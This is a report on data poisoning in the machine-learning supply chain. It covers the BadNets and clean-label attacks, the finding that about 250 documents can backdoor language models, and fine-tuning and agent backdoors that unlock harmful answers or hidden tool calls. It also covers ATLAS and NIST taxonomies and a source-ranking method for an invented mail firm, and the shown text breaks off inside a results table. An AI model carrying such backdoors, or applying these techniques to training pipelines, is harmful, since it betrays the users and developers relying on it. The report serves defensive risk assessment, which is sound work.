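# Data poisoning in the machine-learning supply chain: corrupted labels, chaff data and tainted open datasets

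## What data poisoning is and how training data reaches a model

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker can leave bad examples where the developer will collect them, or alter good examples before they reach the developer, without having to break into the developer's computers or touch the finished model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples.

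### How a model learns from examples

A training example is one item that a model learns from, such as a photograph, an email or a page of text. Many examples carry a label, the answer attached to them: "spam", a caption, or a mark for the better of two replies. Training adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine what output the model gives for an input. For examples $x_i$ with labels $z_i$, the training program looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the sum

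$$\sum_i L(F_\theta(x_i), z_i)$$

as small as possible. Here $F_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output, and the loss $L$ measures how far that output lies from the label. Nothing in the formula tests whether a label is true or who supplied the example. A poisoner changes some of the $x_i$, changes some of the $z_i$, or adds new pairs, and the program then minimises the altered sum exactly as it would have minimised the honest one.

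Developers train language models in stages, and the first and largest, pretraining, uses mostly text from the web. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), so the text already contains the correct answers and nobody has to label it. Whoever writes a web page therefore writes both the training example and its answer. The datasets are far too large for people to read. For example, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens.

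Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as sample conversations that turn a text predictor into an assistant. It lets people with little computing power adapt a model that somebody else has trained. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg point out in *BadNets* (2017) that a few hours on one graphics processor is often enough to fine-tune an image-recognition model, while training one from scratch might take weeks on many.

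### Three things an attacker may want

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, illustrates the possible aims of data poisoning with a classifier that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs.

- General degradation: the poison shifts the boundary between the two classes, so that the classifier gets many ordinary stop signs wrong.
- A targeted error: the classifier gets one particular stop sign wrong, the one the attacker chose, and handles the rest as before.
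- A backdoor: the classifier errs only when the input contains a trigger, meaning a word, string, pattern or context that the attacker picked in advance. A stop sign with a certain sticker becomes a speed limit; without the sticker it stays a stop sign.

General degradation is the crudest of these and the easiest to notice. NIST observes that such attacks usually show up in standard performance figures because they lower accuracy so much. They may also be hard to carry out against modern systems. The clean-looking versions that work on deep neural networks require the attacker to alter a large fraction of the training set, and Cinà and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone could seriously damage such a network this way in practice.

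A targeted error suits an attacker who wants the system to keep working. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, give the example of a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's mail. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but it can send its own to people whose inboxes supply the filter's training data. It has good reason not to break the filter, because that would draw attention.

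An attacker needs more access to use a backdoor, first to the training data and later to the model's input. Getting access to the input is trivial with a public chatbot, because anyone can type a prompt.

### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

Developers usually judge a model on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples that they keep out of training. Gu and colleagues tested how well this protects against poisoning. They took a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, copied some of them, added a small yellow square to the sign in each copy, and relabelled the copied stop signs as speed-limit signs. Then they trained a sign detector on the mixture.

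On clean images, the backdoored detector scored 89.3% on average, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. It classified stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. With a different picture as the trigger, the backdoored detector scored 90.2% on clean images, slightly better than the honestly trained one. The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

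A validation set of clean images does not activate the backdoor because it contains no trigger, and adding more clean images would not help. Some damage did not show in the average accuracy. In the yellow-square version, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. But to recognize this as a problem, a developer would need the same model trained on unpoisoned data for comparison, which somebody who receives a single model does not have.

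*BadNets* assumed a strong attacker, a dishonest contractor who runs the whole training process. Souly and colleagues later assumed a weaker one, who could alter only a fixed number of training examples. They fine-tuned an open language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The poisoned model did about as well on standard language benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without the poison. Souly and colleagues also used as few as 250 poisoned documents during pretraining to plant a different backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the realistic safety training that a commercial model goes through afterwards, so the experiments do not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product.

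### When the label is right and the example is not

Anyone who looks at the training images from the traffic-sign attack will see stop signs labeled as speed limits. Label corruption, which makes labels wrong but leaves the examples unchanged, can be spotted the same way. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker instead alters the example so slightly that its correct label still looks correct to an expert.

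Shafahi and colleagues showed how this can work. A neural network turns an image $x$ into a list of internal values $f(x)$, its features, and the last layer decides the class from those features. Suppose the attacker wants a certain photograph of a fish, the target $t$, to come out as "dog". The attacker starts from a real photograph of a dog, the base $b$, and searches for an image

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - b\|^2.$$

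The right-hand term keeps $p$ close to the dog in its pixels, and the left-hand term brings it close to the fish in its features; $\beta$ sets the balance. A human labeller sees a dog and labels $p$ "dog". During training, the boundary between the classes rotates to put $p$ on the dog side, and the unedited fish photograph, which is right beside $p$ in feature space, ends up on that side too.

In 1,099 runs, each with a different target and a single poison image, the attack succeeded every time, and overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 points from 99.5%. But the setup favored the attacker. The victim retrained only the last layer of a public network whose parameters the attacker knew, and that layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit every example, including the poison. The researchers caution that a 100% success rate is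 not generally possible. When they retrained all the layers, they needed about 50 poison images and reached success rates of up to 60%. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) also cites benchmark results in which attack performance varied widely with the training procedure, the network and the dataset. Almost all the clean-label targeted attacks that NIST reviews have been tested only on images, where an attacker can make tiny changes to pixels that have no equivalent in text.

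The frog and fish experiments show that correctly labelled examples can poison a model, but they provide little evidence of how often this would work against a real developer. They also show that checking every label is not enough to establish that a dataset is clean. This matters where attackers can contribute data but cannot control its labels. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus programs then assign the label.

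### One example on its way to a model

A cyclist might photograph a junction with a stop sign and post the picture on a hobby site. Months later a crawler, a program that fetches web pages in bulk, copies the picture or records its web address. A contractor draws a box around the sign and types "stop". The team that ordered the work publishes the picture with thousands of others on a dataset host, a site such as Hugging Face where people can download datasets. A company that makes driver-assistance software downloads the dataset, runs scripts that remove duplicates and unreadable files, and trains a detector. Once the detector is in use on the road, the company collects drivers' corrections and new camera images to train the next version.

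Several people outside the company could have changed what the model learned: the cyclist, whoever runs the hobby site when the crawler visits, the contractor, anyone with access to the dataset's account on the host, and later the drivers. Each had access to an entry point, a place where someone outside the developer's control can add or change data. Ordinary computer security tries to keep outsiders out, but dataset makers often "invite the outside world in", as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) puts it. The paper distinguishes passive manipulation, in which the attacker leaves corrupted data on the web for a crawler to collect, from active manipulation, in which the attacker sends it directly to a system that collects data, such as a chatbot or a spam filter.

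When a dataset is a list of web addresses, each developer who uses it downloads the images separately, and an address may have changed hands since the list was made. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, cites a finding that an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of image collections such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoored models, also states that whoever controls the hosting can insert poisoned data into the pipeline at any time.

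Training data reaches language models by a similar route, but different people handle it. Their pretraining text comes from the public web, and their fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors. An attacker might infiltrate those contractors, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of altering web pages.

Models can also be poisoned through data collected after they are deployed. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was supposed to learn language from the people who talked to it, but it learned offensive statements from them. NIST describes another case in industrial plants, where operators often retrain their attack detectors on recent sensor readings because the plant's normal behaviour drifts. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can train the detector to ignore a real attack.

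### Honest mistakes, prompt injection and edited weights

Datasets contain many labels that are wrong by accident. A labeller who mistakes a husky for a wolf makes the same entry as a saboteur would, and only the intent differs. Intent matters because a saboteur chooses which labels to change. Cinà and colleagues cite early work in which random label flips could do far less damage than calculated ones. A model that tolerates a few per cent of accidental errors may therefore still fail under the same amount of poison. Confident false statements by language models ("hallucinations") are mostly accidental errors too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trace them to limits in the training data, the training objective or the way the model produces text, and class them mainly as a reliability problem, without an active attacker.

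In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into something a model reads while in use, such as a web page that an assistant opens or an email that it summarises. The model's parameters do not change, and a new session without that text is unaffected. Evasion, in which an attacker alters an image or a file so that an uncorrupted model misclassifies it, also leaves the parameters unchanged. Poisoning changes what the model has learned, so its effects persist from one user to the next. A web page can poison a model if a crawler copies it into a training corpus, and the same page can inject a prompt if an assistant reads it during a task.

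Weight tampering bypasses the training data. The attacker edits the model's parameters, or supplies a model whose parameters are already bad. NIST calls this model poisoning. *BadNets* demonstrates both data poisoning and weight tampering. Gu and colleagues first used poisoned images to give a detector of US signs a backdoor, then retrained it on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The backdoor partly survived, and the new detector scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. Next they multiplied the weights feeding the neurons in the original US model that responded to the trigger. At a factor of 20, accuracy dropped to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs and 68.3% on clean ones. Even a thorough inspection of the training images, which might have found the yellow squares used as triggers, could not have revealed the multiplied weights.

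### From worm signatures to web-scale text

The earliest poisoning attacks came out of computer security. Cinà and colleagues trace them to three papers from 2006. In one, researchers fed fake network traffic to Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise computer worms from suspicious traffic, and misled it about what a worm looks like. An attack on a spam filter followed in 2008. These attacks were designed for particular programs, but around 2012 researchers gave the problem a general mathematical form, with one optimisation inside another, in which the attacker looks for the poison that maximises the error of the model trained on it. Targeted errors and backdoors arrived in 2017. The surveys by Cinà and colleagues and by Goldblum and colleagues agree on that year for targeted poisoning, but the first credits Koh and Liang and the second credits Burkard and Lagesse.

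Meanwhile, datasets grew, and more of their contents came from strangers. The attackers of 2006 and 2008 had to reach a specific detector or filter. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues suggested that an attacker could leave images online and wait for a bot to collect them, and in 2023, Nicholas Carlini and others argued that poisoning web-scale training sets in this way was practical. The *TrojAI Final Report* advises organisations to accept that any large dataset may contain adversarial content.

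## Mapping the entry points and ranking them

Any large dataset may contain hostile content, but a developer cannot inspect all of it with equal care. Sorting the data by how it arrives makes the job manageable, because a check that catches a dishonest labeller will miss a web domain that has changed hands. For each source, the developer asks who can write to it and for how long, what checks the data must pass before training, and whether any damage would last.

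### Labels, live systems, web pages and open datasets

Hired labellers can write labels directly, as can their managers and anyone with a password to the labelling software. Their access usually ends with the contract. A second person may label a sample of the items as a check, but the rest are used in training after only one person has labelled them. Labels are expensive, so developers reuse them each time they retrain, and a wrong label does harm until somebody corrects it. Where a program assigns the labels, an outsider can influence them only by choosing what to submit.

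Live systems, such as spam filters and chatbots, may learn from what people send them. Anyone who can use the product can then write to its training data. For a mail filter that learns from incoming mail, this means every sender on the internet. If the system learns from cameras or other sensors, anyone who can change what the sensors pick up can write to it too. This access lasts as long as the product runs, and often the only check is a limit on volume. How long the damage lasts depends on how the system retrains. A filter that learns only from the last 90 days of mail drops a poisoned message after 90 days, even if nobody notices it, while a filter that adds new mail to a growing archive keeps the message.

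Anyone who can publish a page, edit a wiki or buy a lapsed domain can plant web content. The content has to be online only while a crawler visits, which may be just a few minutes. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a public page just before a scheduled snapshot, so the snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer soon reverts it. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes what a listed web address serves after the dataset's maker has checked it, and can do this for as long as people download from the list. Automatic filters for duplicates and gibberish don't catch a well-written false page. The damage lasts because pretraining costs too much to repeat just to remove a few pages.

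The maker of an open dataset can change it, as can contributors whose additions the maker accepts and anyone who gets into the maker's account or the host's systems. A stranger with no access can publish an altered copy under a similar name. If a developer downloads the dataset once and keeps the file, later changes won't affect the model, but a script that fetches the newest version will pick them up every time it runs. Developers often rely on reputation, judging a dataset by its download count and the age of the account. Deleting a poisoned dataset from the host does not delete the copies people have already made or the datasets they have built from it.

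The "report phishing" button in a mail program fits better under live systems than under labels, although it supplies both a message and a label. An attacker needs mailboxes to send false reports, so the number of mailboxes limits the damage, as it does with other junk.

### Insiders and synthetic data

An employee with write access to the training data does not need any of these routes, and neither does an outsider who has stolen that employee's password. Checks on incoming data will not catch changes made after the data has passed them. Limiting write access to a few people and recording every change helps. The record is part of the data's provenance, the account of where it came from, who changed it and when.

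Synthetic data is produced by another model, so anyone who can influence that model can influence the data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a case involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Developers let an agent work, record its actions (a "trace"), and train a later model on the traces. An attacker who plants something in the agent's environment can corrupt the traces without touching the training pipeline. The paper argues that the resulting backdoor is persistent and hard to remove after deployment. The list of people who can write to a synthetic dataset therefore has to include anyone who can write to what the generating model reads.

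### How ATLAS classifies the same attacks

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The current edition, from July 2026, gives each technique a code and a rating. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the ratings by the level of evidence. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack) or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The ratings therefore do not measure how often an attack happens or how much harm it does.

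These entries bear most directly on training data:

| ATLAS entry | What it covers | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0010.002, Data (under supply-chain compromise) | Compromised open datasets, labels altered at an outside labelling service, ordinary malware in the data | Realized |
| AML.T0020, Training Data Poisoning | Adding, removing or changing samples; altering labels; manipulating feedback and data collection | Realized |
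| AML.T0115.000, Datasets (under Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts) | Publishing a poisoned dataset, either new or an altered copy of a real one | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0059, Erode Dataset Integrity | Corrupting a dataset so that people trust it less and waste resources on repairs | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0109, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | Publishing something sound, gaining users, then releasing a malicious update | Realized |
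| AML.T0046, Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | Flooding a system so that analysts waste time | Feasible |

Older guidance lists MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* as AML.T0019, but the July 2026 file has no entry with that number. AML.T0115.000, which MITRE created on 31 July 2026, covers the same activity and has probably replaced it.

The older version of T0020, MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, describes altered data or labels that plant a backdoor. The July 2026 text adds targeted errors, general degradation and the manipulation of feedback, so today's "Realized" rating applies to a much wider set of attacks than the old definition did.

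The ratings are also hard to apply to a single entry point. T0010.002 covers a poisoned public dataset, a bribed labeller and a virus in a data file with one "Realized" rating, but the narrower entry for publishing a poisoned dataset is rated only "Demonstrated". The higher rating may reflect cases of labelling or malware, and by itself it is no evidence that anyone has corrupted a working company's model through an open dataset. The rug-pull entry has a similar problem, since it covers software as well as data. It does describe a real weakness, which is that people vet datasets hardest when they first adopt them, so an attacker who waits can avoid that scrutiny. In a separate entry on reputation, MITRE describes attackers who collect genuine downloads and favourable ratings before they release anything harmful.

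### How NIST classifies them

NIST first classifies attacks by what the attacker wants to violate: availability (the system stops being useful), integrity (it makes the errors the attacker chose) or privacy. Data poisoning appears under the first two. According to the OECD's summary, NIST also classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge, and adds supply-chain attacks for generative AI. *SAGE* also sorts poisoning by the attacker's aim, and by whether the attacker changes the labels.

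Classifying attacks by aim is useful for designing tests, because a backdoor and a drop in overall accuracy require different tests. It is less useful for deciding which supplier to worry about. The dishonest labeller, the sender of junk mail and the buyer of an expired domain all have the capability that NIST calls "training data control". NIST also leaves attacks on the platforms around a model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, which would cover the theft of a dataset host's password even if the thief used it to poison a dataset.

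NIST separates attackers who control the labels of their poison from those who do not, which helps show what an attacker can do from each entry point. A labeller controls the labels but cannot change the examples. A few wrong labels may be enough for a labeller to get one particular kind of message through a mail filter, if they are on similar messages. Someone who sends mail to the filter controls the message but not its label, unless they also have a mailbox from which to report it. Without one, the sender needs a clean-label attack, and NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically take more poisoned samples. Someone who writes a web page for a language model to learn from controls both the example and its label.

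The mail sender can set off a backdoor just by sending another message with the trigger in it. A labeller would need separate access to the model's input, because the labelling job does not provide it.

Sorting by entry point does not show what the attacker wants. Two attackers with the same access to the same dataset may have different aims, and a developer who records only "open dataset" will not know which tests to run. Adding the attacker's likely aim to each source would help the developer choose them.

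### Two meanings of "chaff"

The word "chaff" comes from the strips of foil that aircraft drop to fill a radar screen with false echoes. In ATLAS, chaff is data that an attacker sends in bulk so that an AI system reports more detections and analysts waste time on them. MITRE now includes a version aimed at AI agents, in which the attacker triggers many minor events or actions that a person has to review or approve.

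Flooding a system with chaff data is poisoning only if the system learns from it. Suppose a security team normally reviews 300 suspicious emails a day, and an attacker sends enough harmless but odd-looking mail to make it 3,000. The team loses hours and may miss a real attack, but if the system learns nothing from the flood, the filter's parameters don't change.

The flood becomes poisoning when it feeds retraining, which can happen without the attacker intending it. The system may save the junk directly as training examples. Analysts with 3,000 alerts waiting may also start to close them in batches as "harmless". If the filter learns from those verdicts, any real phishing message in a batch becomes a training example with the wrong label. The attacker has then corrupted labels without access to the labelling process, and the wrong labels are recorded under the names of trusted analysts.

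In this report, "chaff" means junk data for either purpose, and it counts as data poisoning only if a model learns from it. To tell whether a system faces data poisoning, a developer has to check whether the inputs, or people's decisions about them, are stored where a training script will read them. MITRE's Erode Dataset Integrity entry is a borderline case because it describes corrupted data meant, much like chaff, to make people spend resources on corrections.

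Limits on volume slow both kinds. MITRE recommends setting limits per user, device or other identity, over short and long periods. It warns that attackers may get around them by spreading out requests, switching accounts or stealing credentials.

### A procedure for ranking the sources

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls on organisations to vet their data sources and keep checking provenance. A small team with a dozen sources has to decide which to check first. A simple way to rank them is to multiply how easily an attacker can write to each source by how long the damage would last.

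1. List every source whose contents can reach a training run, including sources that nobody chose on purpose, such as logs, user corrections and the pretraining data of a downloaded model.
2. For each source, write down who can write to it, for how long, what check stands in the way and whether the damage lasts.
3. Turn the first three answers into a score for ease of writing. Give 3 if anyone can write at any time and nothing checks the content; 2 if the attacker needs an account, money or good timing, or has to pass a partial check; and 1 if the attacker needs stolen credentials or help from an insider.
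4. Turn the last answer into a score for lasting damage. Give 1 if the poison drops out by itself at a scheduled retraining, 2 if it stays until somebody finds it, and 3 if the developer could not remove it even after learning of it.
5. Multiply the two scores and sort the list. Break ties by asking which model would do more harm if it failed.

The two scores are multiplied because a source needs both properties to be a serious problem. Adding would tie a source that scores 3 and 1 with one that scores 2 and 2, while multiplying puts the second ahead, 4 to 3. The scores are only ranks, so a source that scores 6 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 3. They also leave out how much poison an attack needs. An accessible source can be useless to an attacker who can place only a handful of examples if the attack needs more.

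An attacker who can see the results also has an easier time, so a developer may want to raise the ease score in such cases. For example, someone with a mailbox behind a phishing filter can see which messages get through, while a labeller whose contract has ended usually cannot see the results. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risks of attacks on machine learning, classifies poisoning attacks by whether the attacker gets feedback during training or once the model is in service. It also separates attackers who have the real training data from those who work with a substitute.

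### An invented firm

Larkspur Mail is an invented firm that filters email for small businesses. Its phishing filter retrains every week on three sets of messages: everything that users have ever reported as phishing, ordinary mail from the last 90 days that nobody reported, and 60,000 older messages that an outside company labelled under a six-week contract.

The firm also has an assistant that explains to users why the filter blocked a message. To build it, an engineer fine-tuned an open language model on a dataset of sample conversations from a dataset host. Every three months, a script downloads the newest version of the dataset and repeats the fine-tuning from the original model.

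| Source | Who can write, and for how long | Check before training | How long damage lasts | Ease × damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text in the open model's pretraining data | Anyone with a page online when the crawler came; closed until Larkspur changes models | The model maker's filters | Larkspur cannot repeat the pretraining | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| User reports | Anyone with a customer's mailbox or a free trial; always open | A script removes duplicates | Until somebody finds the false reports | 2 × 2 = 4 |
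| Conversation dataset | Its maker, and registered users whose additions the maker accepts; reopens every three months | The maker skims additions | Until somebody finds the poison and fine-tunes on a clean copy | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Unreported mail | Anyone who can send email; always open | None | 90 days after the last poisoned message | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Larkspur's own data store | Two engineers, or a thief with their passwords; always open | None, and no record of changes | Larkspur could not tell which messages had changed | 1 × 3 = 3 |
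| Bought labels | About 30 labellers, for six weeks; now closed | A second labeller checked one message in twenty | Until somebody finds the wrong labels | 1 × 2 = 2 |

Larkspur's engineers would probably have left unreported mail off a list of their data sources, because they think of it as what remains after users report the phishing. But the filter learns from this mail what legitimate messages look like, so any sender can add examples, which are labeled "not phishing" unless a user reports them. This entry point scores low only because the messages expire, but a patient attacker can keep sending more.

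The web text ranks first, and Larkspur can do little about it beyond choosing the model carefully and testing it. The evidence that such an attack would work is incomplete, since Souly and colleagues did not put their pretraining backdoors through realistic safety training. A 6 in this row means that Larkspur would be badly placed if poison got through, but it does not imply that anyone is likely to have tried, least of all to harm this one firm.

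The user reports and the conversation dataset tie at 4, but the reports should get attention first because they are the better target for an attacker who is after Larkspur's customers. A failing filter lets phishing through to people who may lose money, whereas a failing assistant gives a bad explanation of a message the filter has already blocked.

Filling in the table also shows where a small change would help. If Larkspur deleted reports after 90 days, their damage score would fall to 1 and the product to 2, though the filter would stop recognizing rare kinds of phishing. For the dataset, the firm could keep one version and record its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. MITRE recommends checking hashes for all AI files. With this check in place, an attacker would have to tamper with both Larkspur's copy and the recorded hash, which would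 lower the ease score to 1. The check gives no protection if the saved version was already poisoned. A record of who changed what in the data store would let the firm undo an engineer's changes, which would lower the damage score there from 3 to 2.

With only three levels, one doubtful answer can reorder the list. If Larkspur's free trial required only a made-up name, the reports might score 3 for ease and would tie with the web text at 6. The written answers are worth keeping because a colleague can dispute "anyone with a free trial" more easily than a score of 2.

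### What regulators ask for

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published guidance written with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies, mainly for organisations that use AI systems. It divides data risks into the supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, a gradual change in the data a system sees. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the agencies urge organisations to model threats while planning a system, then to validate data and control access as they collect it. They also warn about split-view poisoning through expired domains.

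Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components, which can include downloaded models. Providers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The article does not set a maximum poison rate or prescribe a particular test.

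These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the 2028 date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Larkspur's filter would probably fall outside both groups. A system that protects critical digital infrastructure can be high-risk, but the Act's recitals exclude components that serve only cybersecurity.

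## How much poisoned data an attack needs

Larkspur's ranking left out how much poisoned data an attack needs, which can move a source up or down the list. An attacker who needs to poison a percentage of the data has to control something big, such as a labelling company or a dataset host, but one who needs only a few hundred documents can use almost any entry point that is open to the public. For example, someone with a few free-trial mailboxes could not supply 1% of a large mail archive, but could report 100 messages in an afternoon.

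Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues cite earlier pretraining experiments in which the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. Developers train bigger models on more text, about 20 tokens per parameter by a common rule of thumb, so a fixed percentage gets harder to reach as models grow. If each document has 1,680 tokens, 0.1% of the training data is about 7,000 documents for a 600-million-parameter model and about 155,000 for a 13-billion-parameter model.

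If an attack takes the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size, larger models are easier to poison, because their developers have to collect text from more places where an attacker could have planted them. The attacker would still have to plant more documents than the attack requires, because crawlers miss many pages and filters discard others.

### 250 documents at four model sizes

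Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model and dataset size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

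The researchers measured the gibberish backdoor by comparing the perplexity of a model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when each next token is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably damaged by that point.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The poison in a successful attack amounted to

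$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens},$$

which is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens that the 13-billion-parameter model read, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion that the 600-million-parameter model read. The second percentage is about 22 times the first, yet the attack worked equally well on both models.

The experiment tested only three poison counts, so it shows only that the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents. One model size could need twice as many as another without the experiment detecting it. However, the backdoor appeared at similar stages in training for every model size, after the models had processed similar numbers of poisoned documents, which is some evidence against a large difference.

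Souly and colleagues checked the pattern with a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its training and continued training it with between 0.1% and 5% of examples poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. It also depended somewhat on how many were in each batch, the group of examples processed before each adjustment of the parameters. When batches contained more poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

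### Fine-tuning takes dozens of examples, or hundreds

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for researchers to vary the clean data widely. For their Llama backdoor, which unlocks answers to harmful requests, Souly and colleagues used sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The hundredfold increase barely changed the number of poisoned examples that the attack needed. For the attack success rate (ASR), they fitted the formula

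$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. As $\beta$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate climbs towards 86%. To reach 80%, the formula requires about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas could fit the same runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

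Researchers repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters, made far more difference than the size of the dataset. The attack needed only 20 poisoned examples at the largest learning rate, compared with 90 at the smallest.

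Two later studies support the constant-count pattern in fine-tuning, but their counts differ widely. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) used poisoned examples whose replies contained only a one-word agreement and no harmful text. The attack's effect levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples, and this changed little between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples or between Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Several open models followed the agreement with a harmful answer, while GPT-3.5 tended to stop after agreeing.

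*SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an agent issue hidden tool calls, found that attacks needed many more poisoned examples. It fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times and counted a run as a success if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common once there were about 1,000. The study is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama experiment because the amount of benign data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples.

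In *SilentCall*, the percentage of poisoned examples still mattered because the backdoor stopped being hidden once they outnumbered the benign ones. Benign examples teach the model when to leave the behaviour out. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor and enough benign ones to conceal it, and a very small fine-tuning set may not have room for both.

A patient contributor to a source like Larkspur's conversation dataset might get 50 poisoned conversations accepted under one name, but 1,000 would probably require several accounts or a careless maintainer. The developer can't know in advance how many an attack would need, because that depends on the behaviour the attacker wants and on the developer's training settings.

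If an attack needs the same number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset, spot checks also become less effective as the dataset grows. Suppose a developer reads 200 randomly chosen examples from a set of 10,000 that contains 50 poisoned ones. The chance of seeing at least one is about 63%, though the developer still has to recognise it as poisoned. If the set grows to 100,000 and still contains 50, the attack works almost as well, but the chance of seeing one falls to about 10%.

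### Clean data mixed in and clean data afterwards

Adding clean data to a poisoned set does little to weaken a backdoor, but continuing to train on clean data after the poison has stopped can weaken it. Souly and colleagues took Pythia models with a backdoor that made them switch to German and trained them on at least 1,700 further batches without poison. The attack success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was later the stronger of the two. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers drew no general rule.

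The effect was stronger in fine-tuning. When all the poison came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate of the Llama backdoor close to zero. In the earlier result, 100,000 clean examples made almost no difference because the poison was spread through the whole run. The model kept training on new poisoned examples until near the end, so it never had a long stretch of clean data in which to lose the behaviour.

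An outsider who plants web pages usually can't choose where in training they appear. After pretraining, the developer normally does a long stretch of post-training, which is fine-tuning and similar work on cleaner data. Whether 250 documents are enough to compromise a finished product depends on how much of the backdoor survives post-training.

### A backdoor in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor through the whole training process. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned only the pretraining data. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes computer commands, in three steps: copying sample answers, learning which of two replies people prefer, and practising on tasks that a program could score. The backdoor made the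 agent issue a harmful command chosen in advance.

The main runs had a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens and compared two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the harmful command appeared at least once. They also reported how often it appeared in a single try.

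| Model size | Ordinary text, at least once in 32 | Ordinary text, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
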